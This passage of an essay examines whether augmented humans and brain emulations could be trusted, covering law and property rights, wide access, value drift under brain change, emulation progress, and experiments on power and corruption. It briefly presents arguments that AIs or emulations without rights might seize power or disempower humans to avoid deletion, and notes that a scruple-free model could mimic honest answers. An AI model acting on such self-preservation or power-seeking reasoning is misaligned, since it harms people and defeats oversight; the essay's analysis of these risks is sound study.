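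Hanson thinks enforcement matters more than values. If you had to emigrate, he says, you would look for a country with friends, good prices, work that suited you, and protection from theft and murder, rather than study a survey of its people's values. He thinks we should judge future robots in the same way. While their abilities are close to ours, we should want capable, law-abiding trading partners. Once they far surpass us, we will be like pensioners who have retired abroad, with little to sell but plenty of property to protect. Our best hope is that the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with us, because they will then have their own reasons to preserve it.

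He wrote about robots, but the argument applies equally to augmented humans. A retired couple does not need their banker to care about them, so long as the law stops him from emptying their account.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* explains how this could work even if the powerful feel no sympathy. In a lawless group, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. Under law, a very large majority commits in advance to help whoever is attacked. A would-be robber must then persuade most of that majority to switch sides at once, and anyone she approaches may report her. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting her, she will go unreported about 98% of the time when she needs two allies, but only about once in 23,000 attempts when she needs a thousand.

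The system therefore works best when power is spread among many separate agents. It fails if one agent is stronger than all the others combined, and it becomes fragile if three agents hold half the power. Copying makes this worse, because a million emulations of one woman might look like a large and stable population but would be closer to a single plotter if they trusted one another completely. The law would have to count the number of minds that could disagree with one another instead of the number of bodies or copies.

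A clear line between groups is also dangerous, because people are more willing to join an attack when they know which side everyone else will take. The essay favours a wide range of robots and human–robot mixtures, with friendships and trade between them, and warns against giving different groups different laws. Implants and drugs would probably blur the line, because people could use them to different degrees. Emulation would create a much sharper line between minds with bodies and minds without them. The treaty proposed by Annas and colleagues might also create a sharp line by accident, because any children born in violation of it would belong to a group that the law had already singled out.

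Looting a minority also sets a precedent that might threaten the looters later. Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs with property would hesitate to rob humans for this reason. He refers to Martin Niemöller, the pastor whose poem begins with the Nazis coming for other people. But Niemöller at first supported Hitler, and became a dissident only when the regime targeted members of his own congregation. His example shows that the reasoning is sound, but also that an intelligent person can fail to follow it until late.

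Legal rights might give powerful newcomers less reason to attack. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans and AIs are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma under current law. Each side does best by destroying or permanently disempowering the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would be very destructive. They propose giving AIs some of the private-law rights that corporations have, such as the rights to own property and make contracts. A brain emulation without legal rights would be in a similar position. Even with decent human values, it might conclude that seizing power was the only way to avoid deletion.

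One commenter on Hanson's post replied that the law must also prevent anyone from centralising power. The need for this safeguard is the main weakness of Hanson's argument, because property rights protect a pensioner only while no single neighbour can overrule the court.

### The dilemma of wide access

Sharing augmentation widely would keep power from collecting in a few hands. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen also thinks that restricting it would be largely infeasible and would justifiably cause conflict. He adds that governments without access to intelligence amplification might rush to build powerful AI to avoid being overtaken.

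But wide access also gives more people the means to do great harm, and in some cases it could weaken the institutions that restrain them. Benson-Tilsen considers whether amplified researchers would stay ahead of their regulators, as tax evaders sometimes do. Smarter people come up with new ideas faster, while regulation depends on slow explanation and negotiation, mostly among people who are already alive and would gain little from amplification.

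The best number of augmented people depends on what each could do alone. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that the chance of someone using an ability to dominate society is 20% if one person has it, and falls in inverse proportion to the number of people who have it. Suppose also that each user has an independent chance of causing a catastrophe, which is one in ten billion for someone with a memory implant and one in 10,000 for someone with a genius for designing viruses.

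| People with the ability | Chance of domination | Chance of catastrophe, memory implant | Chance of catastrophe, virus design |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20% | almost 0 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.2% | almost 0 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.002% | 0.0001% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00002% | 0.01% | almost 100% |

A million people could have the memory implant at very little risk. For virus design, the combined risk is lowest, at about 0.9%, when around 45 people have the ability. Those 45 would be the only people able to make such weapons, which makes them a fair example of a sinister elite. The table doesn't account for other augmented people stopping an attack. If defence were easy, this could make wide access much safer.

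Vinge's remedy therefore suits improvements in memory or alertness, and implants that help people communicate. The main danger of these enhancements is the advantage they give over people who lack them, and that advantage disappears when everyone has them. Drugs would be the easiest to share because they are cheap to copy and need no surgery.

Large genetic increases in intelligence raise both problems in the dilemma. If only rich families could buy them, they might create the hereditary elite that Fukuyama feared, but if everyone could, many more people would be able to invent a weapon. Governments would at least have time to prepare while the children grew up.

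Emulation is the hardest case, because giving everyone the software would not make them equal. A person with one rented computer could run one slow copy of herself, while the owner of a data centre could run thousands of fast ones. Secure ownership of computing time would protect a poor person's emulation from having its time stolen, but would also protect the rich owner's advantage. Limiting how much computing any one mind could use might reduce the risk of domination, but even a single fast emulation of a gifted biologist could be dangerous.

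A company can offer everyone the same external AI system and train it to refuse requests for help with weapons, though such safeguards are imperfect. Nobody knows how to limit a person's abilities in the same way, for example by raising a child who excels at medicine but can't design viruses.

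## Whether values survive a change of brain or substrate

Vinge's fear and Salamon's hope both depend on augmentation leaving people's values unchanged. If those values change, Vinge has less reason to worry about ancient rivalries, but Salamon can no longer rely on human sympathy. The assumption is more likely to hold for some methods of augmentation than for others, because each method has to preserve something different to keep values intact.

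### What each method must preserve

An implant adds to the brain but leaves it in place. The person's values survive if the circuits and chemicals that produce them keep working as before.

Gradual replacement would swap the brain's cells for artificial parts, a few at a time, while the person went on living. Each part would have to respond to its neighbours as the old cell did. It would also have to change with experience as the old cell would have, or the person might lose the ability to learn from mistakes.

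Copying means scanning a brain and running the result as software. The scan has to capture whatever in the brain shapes a person's choices, and the software has to use it as the brain did. No living tissue remains to make up for anything the scan misses. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), mapping a brain's wiring currently means preserving the brain chemically after death and cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick. Because the original person would be dead, nobody could compare the copy's conduct with what that person would have done.

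Imitation involves training a model on what a person has written, said and done until its behaviour resembles theirs, without using any information about their brain. Only the behaviour has to match, so the model may lack whatever produced that behaviour in the person.

### Chalmers's silicon neurons

The best-known argument that a mind can survive a change of substrate comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. It supports a form of functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on what the parts of a system do, not on what they are made of. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond to incoming signals just as the neurons did. The rest of the brain would therefore work as before, and the person would behave as before, still saying that tomatoes look bright red.

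If the finished silicon brain has no conscious experience, the person's experience must have disappeared at some point. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron took him from full experience to none. If it faded, there was a stage at which he saw only the faintest pink and sincerely insisted that he was seeing bright red, though his reasoning was intact. Chalmers found both possibilities implausible and concluded that the silicon brain would very probably be conscious.

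In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers asked whether an uploaded person would still be the same person. A scan that leaves the original alive seems to produce somebody else, since the original still exists. But if doctors replaced 1% of a brain each month, the person would surely survive the first month, and the same reasoning would apply to every later month. Chalmers thought gradual uploading was the best choice for anyone who wanted to survive uploading.

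Other people have less reason to care whether a copy of the tax lawyer is conscious or is still *her*, because it would try to run the firm either way. Their safety depends on whether every chip does exactly what its neuron did. If it does, her ambition and her conscience both survive, even if her conscious experience changes or disappears. Chalmers could assume such an exact replacement in a thought experiment, but engineers would have to build it.

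Chips that closely match the parts of the brain they replace could still change a person's values, because small errors could add up. Suppose each monthly replacement weakens the lawyer's concern for other people by 1%. Nobody would notice any single step, but after 100 months she would have only about 37% of it left (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Random errors would partly cancel out, since some replacements would make her kinder, but errors would build up if every chip had the same fault, such as responding a little too weakly to one of the brain's chemicals.

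### Hormones, hunger and having something to lose

Neurons also respond to hormones in the blood, and many motives begin outside the brain. An empty stomach makes people hungry and often irritable, and stress hormones prepare them to fight or run away. A copy of the lawyer's neurons without these signals from the body might remember being afraid of poverty but no longer get the sinking feeling that used to send her back to the office.

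Coeckelbergh (2011), in *Vulnerable Cyborgs*, argues that minds need bodies because they develop and work only by interacting with their surroundings. He points out that even Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who looks forward to uploading, thinks an uploaded mind would need a body, because so much of human thought is about bodily needs and desires.

Coeckelbergh also connects caring with vulnerability. Anyone who loves a friend or a house can be hurt by the loss, so a being that nothing could hurt would have to stop caring about everything outside itself, including other people. He doesn't think augmented beings could become invulnerable, because they would still depend on machines and on one another. But an emulation with a saved copy in another building would have less to lose than a living person, and might find it harder to sympathise with people who have only one life.

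A functionalist can reply that software could do the same job as hormones. Programmers could reproduce each hormone's effects on the neurons and give the emulation a virtual body that gets tired and hungry. This seems right in principle, but a living person's glands set some limits on her moods, whereas the people running an emulation would decide how much simulated adrenaline it got. For example, an employer could make every copy slightly anxious after finding that this made them work harder.

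A person's values may also depend less on her body than they seem to. The man with ALS who used his implant for nearly two years was paralysed, and he still cared enough about his work to keep a full-time job. His hormones still worked, though, so his case doesn't settle the matter. Even if a mind without a body did want different things, they might not be worse, because some of the evolutionary baggage that worries Vinge may come from hormones.

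### Gambling on dopamine drugs

Patients whose brains have undergone small physical changes provide better evidence than thought experiments. Parkinson's disease kills cells that produce dopamine, a chemical that affects both movement and motivation. Drugs called dopamine agonists act on the brain in dopamine's place. Some patients who take them start to gamble, and others develop compulsive shopping, eating or sexual behaviour. Doctors call all of these impulse control disorders.

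The largest study, *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Weintraub, Koester and Potenza, 2010), assessed 3,090 patients at a single point in time. The assessors did not know which drugs each patient took. Of the patients on an agonist, 17.1% had at least one of these disorders, compared with 6.9% of the others. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found nearly the same rates among 470 patients, 15.4% and 6.9%. A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, found the disorders in 12.7% of 613 patients with Parkinson's and 1.6% of 179 people without it.

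Rates are much higher when researchers follow patients over time and count everyone who ever develops a disorder. In *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed 411 patients and estimated that about 46% developed one within five years. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Impulse-control disorders common in Parkinson's patients taking dopamine agonists* breaks this down into 51.5% of patients who had taken an agonist and 12.4% of those who never had.

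None of these studies assigned the drugs at random, so the patients who took agonists may already have differed from the rest. But Corvol and colleagues found that the risk rose with the dose and length of treatment, and that the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped taking agonists. They found no strong association between the disorders and levodopa, the other main Parkinson's drug, which the brain converts into dopamine. These findings are hard to explain unless agonists cause many of the cases.

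The drugs may strengthen a weakness that a patient had previously kept under control, rather than create these urges from nothing. In the Spanish study, patients with a disorder were more likely to have had one before or to have been impulsive before they fell ill. Such an effect would be a problem for augmentation, since most people have a weakness of some kind.

These patients' values have changed, because values, as defined earlier, include drives. One could argue otherwise, since many of the patients are horrified by what they are doing. But a drive that overrides everything else determines what a person does with her abilities, so her family will lose its savings whether or not she regrets it.

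### Personality after deep brain stimulation

The evidence about deep brain stimulation is more disputed. Philosophers have often assumed that it alters patients' personality, identity or sense of self. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, in *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, reviewed more than 1,535 articles and found that theoretical writing about such changes was growing while first-hand studies that might confirm them remained scarce. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, replied that this was a reason to deflate the bubble but not to burst it. (Savulescu, who wanted drugs to improve people's morals, was one of them.)

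Some of the later evidence is reassuring. *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024) asked 49 people with Parkinson's which of their characteristics they would least like to lose. Six and twelve months after surgery, most had not lost those characteristics, and their care partners agreed. Some patients regained part of what they had lost to the illness. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* reports that stimulation did not significantly change patients' values, at least as reflected in the activities they preferred.

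Pham and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, gave 40 patients standard personality tests before surgery and again after three months of stimulation. Relatives reported that the patients had become more likely to act without thinking. *Becoming more oneself?* points out that the patients themselves reported no change in this respect.

Other studies found the same kind of disagreement. In *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation* (2023), patients, caregivers and clinicians gave similar ratings before the operation. Afterwards the caregivers' and clinicians' ratings got significantly worse, but the patients' did not. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025), Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues asked 17 patients with stimulators and their close relatives to look back on how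 the patients had changed. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable. Their relatives more often thought the patients had become less agreeable, though the paper gives the number of relatives who thought this as four in one place and seven in another.

That study was small and had no untreated comparison group, and the patients had lived with their stimulators for a median of four years, during which their disease would have progressed. Doctors also usually reduce a patient's dopamine medication after the operation, so it is hard to separate the effects of the stimulation from those of the lower dose. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, name the lack of randomised trials as a general weakness of the research.

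Large changes of character are therefore probably uncommon after deep brain stimulation, and small ones are hard to measure. The disagreement between patients and relatives matters more for augmentation than the average size of the change. If a brain implant made the tax lawyer slightly more ruthless, she might be the last person to notice, and she would be sincere in saying she felt like herself. Relatives can also be wrong, and a husband who has spent years as a carer may have changed too.

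### When a tumour changes conduct

Brain damage can affect conduct much more dramatically. *Right Orbitofrontal Tumor With Pedophilia Symptom and Constructional Apraxia Sign* (Burns and Swerdlow, 2003) describes a 40-year-old teacher who began collecting child pornography and made advances to his stepdaughter. He knew this was wrong. Doctors found a large tumour affecting his orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the brain just above the eyes. His urges disappeared after surgeons removed the tumour, came back when it regrew, and disappeared again after a second operation.

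Eslinger and Damasio's *Severe Disturbance of Higher Cognition after Bilateral Frontal Lobe Ablation* (1985) describes the clearest case of brain damage that spared the intellect. The patient, known as EVR, was a successful accountant until surgeons removed a tumour along with parts of both frontal lobes. Afterwards he still scored well above average on intelligence tests, had a good memory, and could reason sensibly about moral dilemmas in an interview. But he lost his job, went bankrupt and was soon twice divorced.

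Conscience seems to involve several parts of the brain rather than one. *Lesion Network Localization of Criminal Behavior* (Darby et al., 2018) examined 17 patients who began breaking the law after brain damage. The damage was in different places, but the damaged areas were all connected to a single network, which other research links with moral decisions. Most people with damage in these areas never commit a crime, so the damage can't be the whole explanation.

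A small physical change to the brain can thus shift a person's motives while leaving her memory and intelligence intact. It usually doesn't, and some of the changes are reversible. But a test of whether an augmented person remembers her wedding and can still do her job could miss a shift in motives. EVR would have passed the memory part, and many of the gamblers might have passed both parts.

### How far brain emulation has got

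Zanichelli and colleagues call a program a simulation if it produces the same outputs as a brain, and an emulation only if it also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail. A simulation of a well-behaved person might therefore behave well for different reasons than the person did, and might stop behaving well if circumstances changed.

The fruit fly is the most complex animal for which researchers have a complete map of the adult brain's connections. Its brain has about 140,000 neurons. Shiu and colleagues used such a map to build a computer model of the fly brain in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons a real fly needs to start feeding. However, all the model's neurons followed the same simple rule, and the model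 left out the slower chemical signals that reflect a fly's internal state, so it could not represent hunger.

Work on larger brains is less complete. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, microscopes can now track activity in nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish and in about a million neurons of a mouse's cortex. Researchers have scanned several zebrafish brains in enough detail to see individual connections but are still correcting the maps. Some simulations approach the human brain in size, but they use simplified neurons. They also don't simulate any particular person's brain, because nobody has mapped a whole human brain.

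The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The real cost might well be higher at present, because mammalian neurons are large and intricate, and people still have to check the computer's tracing of them.

Even a complete map would not show how the brain works. Most maps lack the molecular detail that determines how strongly one neuron affects another, and researchers rarely have both a map and a recording of activity from the same animal. Nobody has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. Researchers also don't know whether a faithful emulation would need to include hormones, individual proteins or the glial cells that surround neurons.

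Zanichelli and colleagues say that brain models still largely leave out neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin change how whole groups of neurons respond. This is the most worrying omission for anyone who hopes to copy human values, because dopamine agonists, which disturb this system, can turn a careful pensioner into a gambler.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, think that detailed human emulations may be decades away, if they are possible at all, but that AI could speed up the research. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem.

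### What an unfinished emulation might lack

The first useful emulation of a human brain will probably be incomplete, and its makers may take longer to notice missing scruples than missing abilities. They can easily test whether it speaks or writes working software. It is much harder to test whether it would feel guilty after committing a crime if it has never had the chance to commit one. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the field has no standard way to evaluate even emulations of simple animals.

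Machine learning could make this worse. When engineers don't know how some part of the brain works, they can put an artificial network in its place and train it until the whole emulation performs well. Researchers already set the unknown parameters in some models of fly vision by training the models on a visual task. But a replacement can perform well without working the way the original did. If the original part made the lawyer hesitate before deceiving a client, a replacement without that effect might score better.

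The brain's fast electrical signals are easier to model than the slow changes by which neurons learn over hours and days. An emulation with only the fast signals might match a person very closely for half a minute and then diverge from her. That is enough time to answer a question or finish a sentence as she would, but remorse often takes longer. Adding an artificial learning system would make the emulation far more useful, but it would then learn in a way no human does.

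Bradley and Saad imagine a company that scans the brains of thousands of volunteers and builds an emulation called Emma, whose settings are averages across all of them. At first she can hardly think. After trial and error equivalent to several million years of brain activity, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and she needs the equivalent of about another million years to think coherently. The company then tests what she wants, alters her whenever it dislikes the answer, and erases her memory of the test.

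Bradley and Saad tell this story to show how badly people might treat a conscious machine. It also shows that an emulation of a human brain need not be a copy of any human. The public in the story takes comfort in humanity's fairly good record with human brains, but that record comes from raising children, and nobody raised Emma. Her values are whatever remained after the company's last adjustment. They might be admirable, but Salamon's reason for trusting emulations, that they would start with our values, would not apply to her.

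EVR's history suggests one limit to the danger. He lost much of his judgement about his own affairs along with his sense of responsibility, and he couldn't keep a job. Someone with those problems is unlikely to be able to seize control of a country, and an emulation with a similar defect might also be too disorganised to carry out a long plan. This limit matters less if somebody else supplies the plan and starts a fresh copy for each step, because the emulation then only needs to be good at short tasks.

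### Imitating a person from her answers

Language models can already imitate particular people to some extent, without any information about their brains. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model use each transcript to answer questions as that person. On a standard survey of social attitudes, the models' answers matched the people's about 69% of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers about 81% of the time, so the models were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. The models predicted personality test scores better than choices in economic games.

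A larger set of tests in 2025 gave weaker results. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, by Peng and colleagues, compared people with models that had detailed information about them, in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and their model's was only about 0.2, so the models accounted for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation between people. The models' answers also varied less than people's.

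A model can be right most of the time and still contain little information about the individual. If 90% of people say they would return a lost wallet, a model that always predicts "yes" will be right nine times in ten, but it will be wrong about everyone who would keep the money, and those are the cases that matter to anyone worried about dangerous people.

Future models will probably do better, but even perfect answers would be weak evidence that a model shares a person's motives. Suppose the tax lawyer would tell an interviewer 95 times out of 100 that she'd never cheat a client. A model without scruples that had learned to answer as she does would give the same answer just as often. Since the answer is equally likely whether or not the model has her scruples, it shouldn't change anyone's opinion about whether the model has them.

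Zanichelli and colleagues make a similar point about a language model trained on someone's diary. It might reproduce her style and opinions very well. But if someone asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably invent one, whereas a true emulation would either remember the event or say that it didn't. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of her brain. A million-word diary has around six million characters, and English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so the diary holds about one bit for every 14,000 neurons.

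This comparison slightly underestimates the model, which already contains a lot of information about people in general and needs the diary only to learn how the writer differs from them. Perhaps a few million bits are enough to capture most of what makes her unusual in ordinary life, but they would still be a poor guide to what she would do in a situation that neither she nor anyone like her has written about. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend testing emulations by making controlled changes to a model's circumstances and internal workings, which would reveal more than another thousand survey questions. But the lawyer has never governed a country with a million copies of herself, so even a tester with complete records of her life would have nothing to compare the result with.

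## Whether power and intelligence make human motives more dangerous

Many people who have governed countries behaved much worse in office than they had before. The usual explanation is that power corrupts, a phrase people use for three different claims. The first is that power changes people, so that a decent person becomes selfish after getting it. The second is that power reveals people, because it lets them act on wishes they previously had to hide. The third is that power attracts people who were already dangerous.

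Each claim calls for a different precaution. If power changes people, interviewing candidates for augmentation will achieve little, however honest they are, and it would be safer to limit what any of them can do. If power reveals people, supervisors could grant it gradually and watch how they use it. If power attracts the wrong people, a lottery would be better than a call for volunteers. Ajeya Cotra, in *Does power corrupt?*, points out that what a good person should do can also depend on which claim is true. If power would corrupt her, she should avoid it, but if bad people merely tend to seek it, she should seek it too, to make up for them. Cotra suspects that the tendency of bad people to seek power is the more robust pattern. For example, she thinks Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a failed cryptocurrency exchange, was changed very little by his billions.

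The calculation *p* × *H* also depends on which claim is true. If power changes people or reveals their character, augmenting someone raises both the chance that she does harm (*p*) and the harm she could do (*H*). If power only attracts the wrong people, *p* is higher among those who seek augmentation, but augmenting a particular person does not raise it.

### Sincere rebels and selfish chiefs

In *Why Does Power Corrupt?* (2008), Yudkowsky offered an evolutionary reason why power might change people. Suppose two men in an ancestral tribe want to replace the chief. One says he wants more wives and a bigger share of the meat, and nobody supports him. The other says that the chief is greedy and the tribe deserves better. He means it, so he is convincing, and the tribe puts him in charge. Once there, he enjoys power and comes to believe that his hard work has earned him extra meat and that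 his own children need more help than other people's. He leaves more descendants than if he had kept his word, and they inherit both his sincere indignation and his tendency to change once in power.

On this account the rebel never lies, because he doesn't know how he will feel once he wins. The tax lawyer might likewise sincerely promise to use her extra speed to help clients who can't afford a lawyer, and she would pass a perfect lie detector test.

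The theory is easy to believe because it explains a pattern most people had already noticed, but it is hard to test. Yudkowsky also acknowledged that hunter-gatherer bands tend to be fairly equal, and that the men combine against anyone who rises too far above them. A selfish chief may therefore not have had much opportunity to collect wives. Yudkowsky also thought people could resist the temptation to abuse power. He once wrote an account of a reporter who had treated him unfairly, and felt a rush of pleasure when he realised he could make the man look as bad as he liked. He recognised the feeling and never sent the piece. But he thought that someone who has resisted such a temptation should look for ways to avoid unchecked power rather than conclude that she can be trusted with it.

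Power could also make people behave worse without a special instinct causing it. A commenter in a later discussion of Yudkowsky's post suggested that rulers act on random ideas because their yes-men assure them the ideas are good. Flattery could therefore lead to any kind of bad behaviour, whereas an evolved appetite should lead rulers towards the same few vices, such as having many sexual partners. The commenter thought the problem of yes-men showed the value of an official opposition. An augmented ruler might find one hard to arrange, because even critics who weren't afraid of her would struggle to follow her reasoning.

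A reader of Cotra's essay described another temptation, to keep saving one's influence for a more important occasion. Politicians who stay silent about a bad leader often tell themselves they will speak up when it matters. An emulation that expected to live for a thousand years could put off doing good for most of that time.

### Leaders dividing money

Historical evidence can't easily separate the three claims, because rulers don't come to power at random. Experimenters can assign small amounts of power at random, which removes the effect of ambition. The most useful experiments are in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015), because they gave participants real control over other people's money.

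For their first experiment, Bendahan and colleagues recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and made 162 of them leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to pay herself and her followers, who were sitting in the same room and had no say. With a single follower, the default was 220 points for the leader and 190 for the follower. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower got 20 more, or take 50 more points so that the follower lost 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 more points while their followers lost 180. The researchers counted a leader as corrupt if she chose either option that increased her own points but reduced the total. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader did so.

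| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---:|---:|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The second experiment followed 168 leaders through three stages of five decisions each. Before anyone knew who would lead, the experimenters asked all participants what a responsible leader should choose. Only about 3% named the selfish option, and everyone heard the result. All the leaders started with one follower. In the second stage, 72 of them received two more followers, and in the third stage these leaders could also choose the very selfish option.

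The share of leaders expected to choose selfishly all five times rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39% in the group that gained power, while it stayed between 13% and 15% in the other group. Many leaders who had not called the selfish option responsible broke their own rule and chose it anyway, and promotion made this much more common. In the last two stages, 81% of those with more power chose it at least once, compared with 53% of those with little power.

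Leaders who scored high on a questionnaire about honesty made fewer selfish decisions at the start, but power worsened their conduct about as much as anyone else's. This is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to augment visibly altruistic people, who may still behave worse as they gain power.

The experiments show that unchecked power led people to behave worse, but they do not show that it changed what people wanted. Most of the increase in the second experiment came when leaders received an option that paid three times as much extra money. A student who would not cheat for 50 points might cheat for 150 without becoming any greedier. Adding followers also made selfishness easier on the conscience, because the same 60-point loss was split among three followers, who each lost only 20. The results fit the idea that power reveals the motives people already have about as well as the idea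 that it changes them.

The difference matters less for assessing the risk from augmented beings than it does for psychology, because augmentation would also increase the rewards for bad behaviour and spread the harm over more victims. If people behave worse under those conditions, *p* rises with *H* whether or not their characters change. How far it rises is unknown, because the largest payment in the second experiment was about $98, far less than the reward for seizing a government.

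Bendahan and colleagues also measured testosterone in the leaders' saliva. Power had more than twice as strong an effect on leaders with levels well above average as on those with levels well below it. Mead et al. (2018) proposed that narcissism might connect power with corruption, and so expected power to increase narcissism most in people with high testosterone. Dolan (2018) reports in *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* that Mead's team found higher testosterone linked to a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. If the link is causal, a careful employer might turn down an emulation's simulated testosterone. But Bendahan and colleagues did not assign the leaders' testosterone levels, so some other difference between the leaders could explain their result.

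### Feeling powerful

Most experiments on power have not given participants any actual power. Researchers usually ask people to write about a time when they felt powerful, then observe how they behave.

In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), Katherine DeCelles and colleagues tested whether the effect of power depends on moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's idea of herself. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, they asked 173 working adults and 102 undergraduates to rate the importance of various moral qualities. Some participants wrote about feeling powerful and others about an ordinary day. The undergraduates then heard that they shared a pool of 500 points with other people and could each take up to ten. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning a $100 lottery, but taking too many would harm the group.

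DeCelles and colleagues found that people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one acted less selfishly. They found the same pattern in a survey of working adults. They thought that feeling powerful made people with a strong moral identity notice moral questions more and people with a weak one notice them less.

This supports the claim that power reveals people, as does other research. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* describes an experiment in which people who felt powerful rated their own personalities more consistently and felt more authentic. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) reports a meta-analysis in which Tyler Sabey, who teaches at the school, and colleagues combined more than 400 studies. They found that power affects behaviour more through emotions than through thinking,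 and amplifies traits leaders already have. An earlier review, *Interpersonal Power* (2013), concluded that power can both change the people who have it and free them to express themselves, so their individual traits may decide whether the result is good or bad.

If this is right, augmentation would strengthen the traits each person already has and so exaggerate the differences between people. But the evidence is weaker than it appears. There are many studies, but several well-known results about feeling powerful have failed to replicate.

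Some findings about how power changes people were not reproduced in later experiments. In 2006, Galinsky and colleagues tested whether power affects the ability to see things from another person's point of view by asking people to draw a letter E on their own foreheads. Those who had been thinking about having power were more likely to draw it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to everyone else. Bendahan and colleagues cite this research as a reason to expect powerful people to behave badly, but Many Labs 3, a project involving many universities, repeated the experiment in 2016 and did not find the effect. Other researchers had reported that "power posing", or standing in an expansive posture, raised people's testosterone and made them take more risks. Ranehill and colleagues (2015) found that it made people feel more powerful but had neither of those effects. Later experiments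 with 603 people did not find that power did much to improve their golf putting or other motor skills.

Psychologists have also become more doubtful about experiments that use a small cue to try to change later behaviour. Independent teams have repeated at least 52 of these "social priming" experiments, and none found a significant effect in the original direction. Of 18 repetitions that included one of the original researchers, 12 found such an effect. Lammers et al. defend the method of asking people to recall having power. They found that it affects confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour when the memory comes easily, and they suggest that some replications failed because participants struggled to think of an example. That is possible, but defenders of the method could explain almost any failure this way.

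The largest test of whether feeling powerful makes people less kind is Zhu, He and Sun's (2024) *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, which combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants in all. On average, a temporary feeling of power made no significant difference to how much people helped others. The effect depended on whether other people could see the behaviour and on what kind of appeal for help the participants received. It did not seem to depend on how they were made to feel powerful.

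An average of zero could mean that feeling powerful has no effect, or that it makes some people kinder and others more selfish, as DeCelles and colleagues found, and the two effects cancel out. Only more tests of moral identity could settle this. For now, the experiments with real money deserve more weight, even though there are fewer of them, because an augmented being would have real power, not just a memory of having it.

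*Powerlessness Also Corrupts* reports that having less power makes people lie more to promote themselves. If augmentation left ordinary people far behind, they might behave worse too, although they would have less opportunity to do harm.

### Whether intelligence makes people cooperate

Augmentation might also improve people's behaviour by making them more intelligent. Harris thought that better reasoning would by itself improve behaviour, while Persson and Savulescu feared making people more intelligent without also improving their characters. Experiments on cooperation give some support to Harris's view.

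In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) grouped people by intelligence test score and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can make a quick gain by cheating a partner who cooperates. The groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but over time the higher-scoring groups came to cooperate almost always, while cooperation declined in the lower-scoring groups. Agreeable and conscientious people also cooperated more, but that effect did not last.

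The more intelligent players seem to have cooperated because it benefited them, not because they were kinder. When the experimenters made each game likely to end sooner, so that a cheat had less to lose, the difference between the groups disappeared. Intelligence apparently helped people see that cheating would hurt them later.

An augmented being may find that cooperating is not in its interest. Suppose each player earns 3 a round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a player who cheats a trusting partner earns 5, after which the partner never cooperates again. The cheater gains 2 now but loses 2 in every later round, so a player should cooperate if the chance of another round is at least 50%. Now suppose one player becomes capable enough to earn 2.8 a round without her partner's help. By cheating, she loses only 0.2 in each later round, so she should cooperate only if the chance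 of another round is above about 91%. If she could earn more than 3 alone, she should always cheat. She could reach this conclusion without any change in her character, and her intelligence would help her work it out.

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos studied players of roughly equal power, each of whom could punish the other. Their result is encouraging about how augmented people might treat one another, but it is little evidence of how they would treat everyone else. Cooperation among augmented people could even be part of the danger, since people need to cooperate to conspire against others. Every participant was also within the ordinary human range of intelligence, so the result does not show what happens far above that range.

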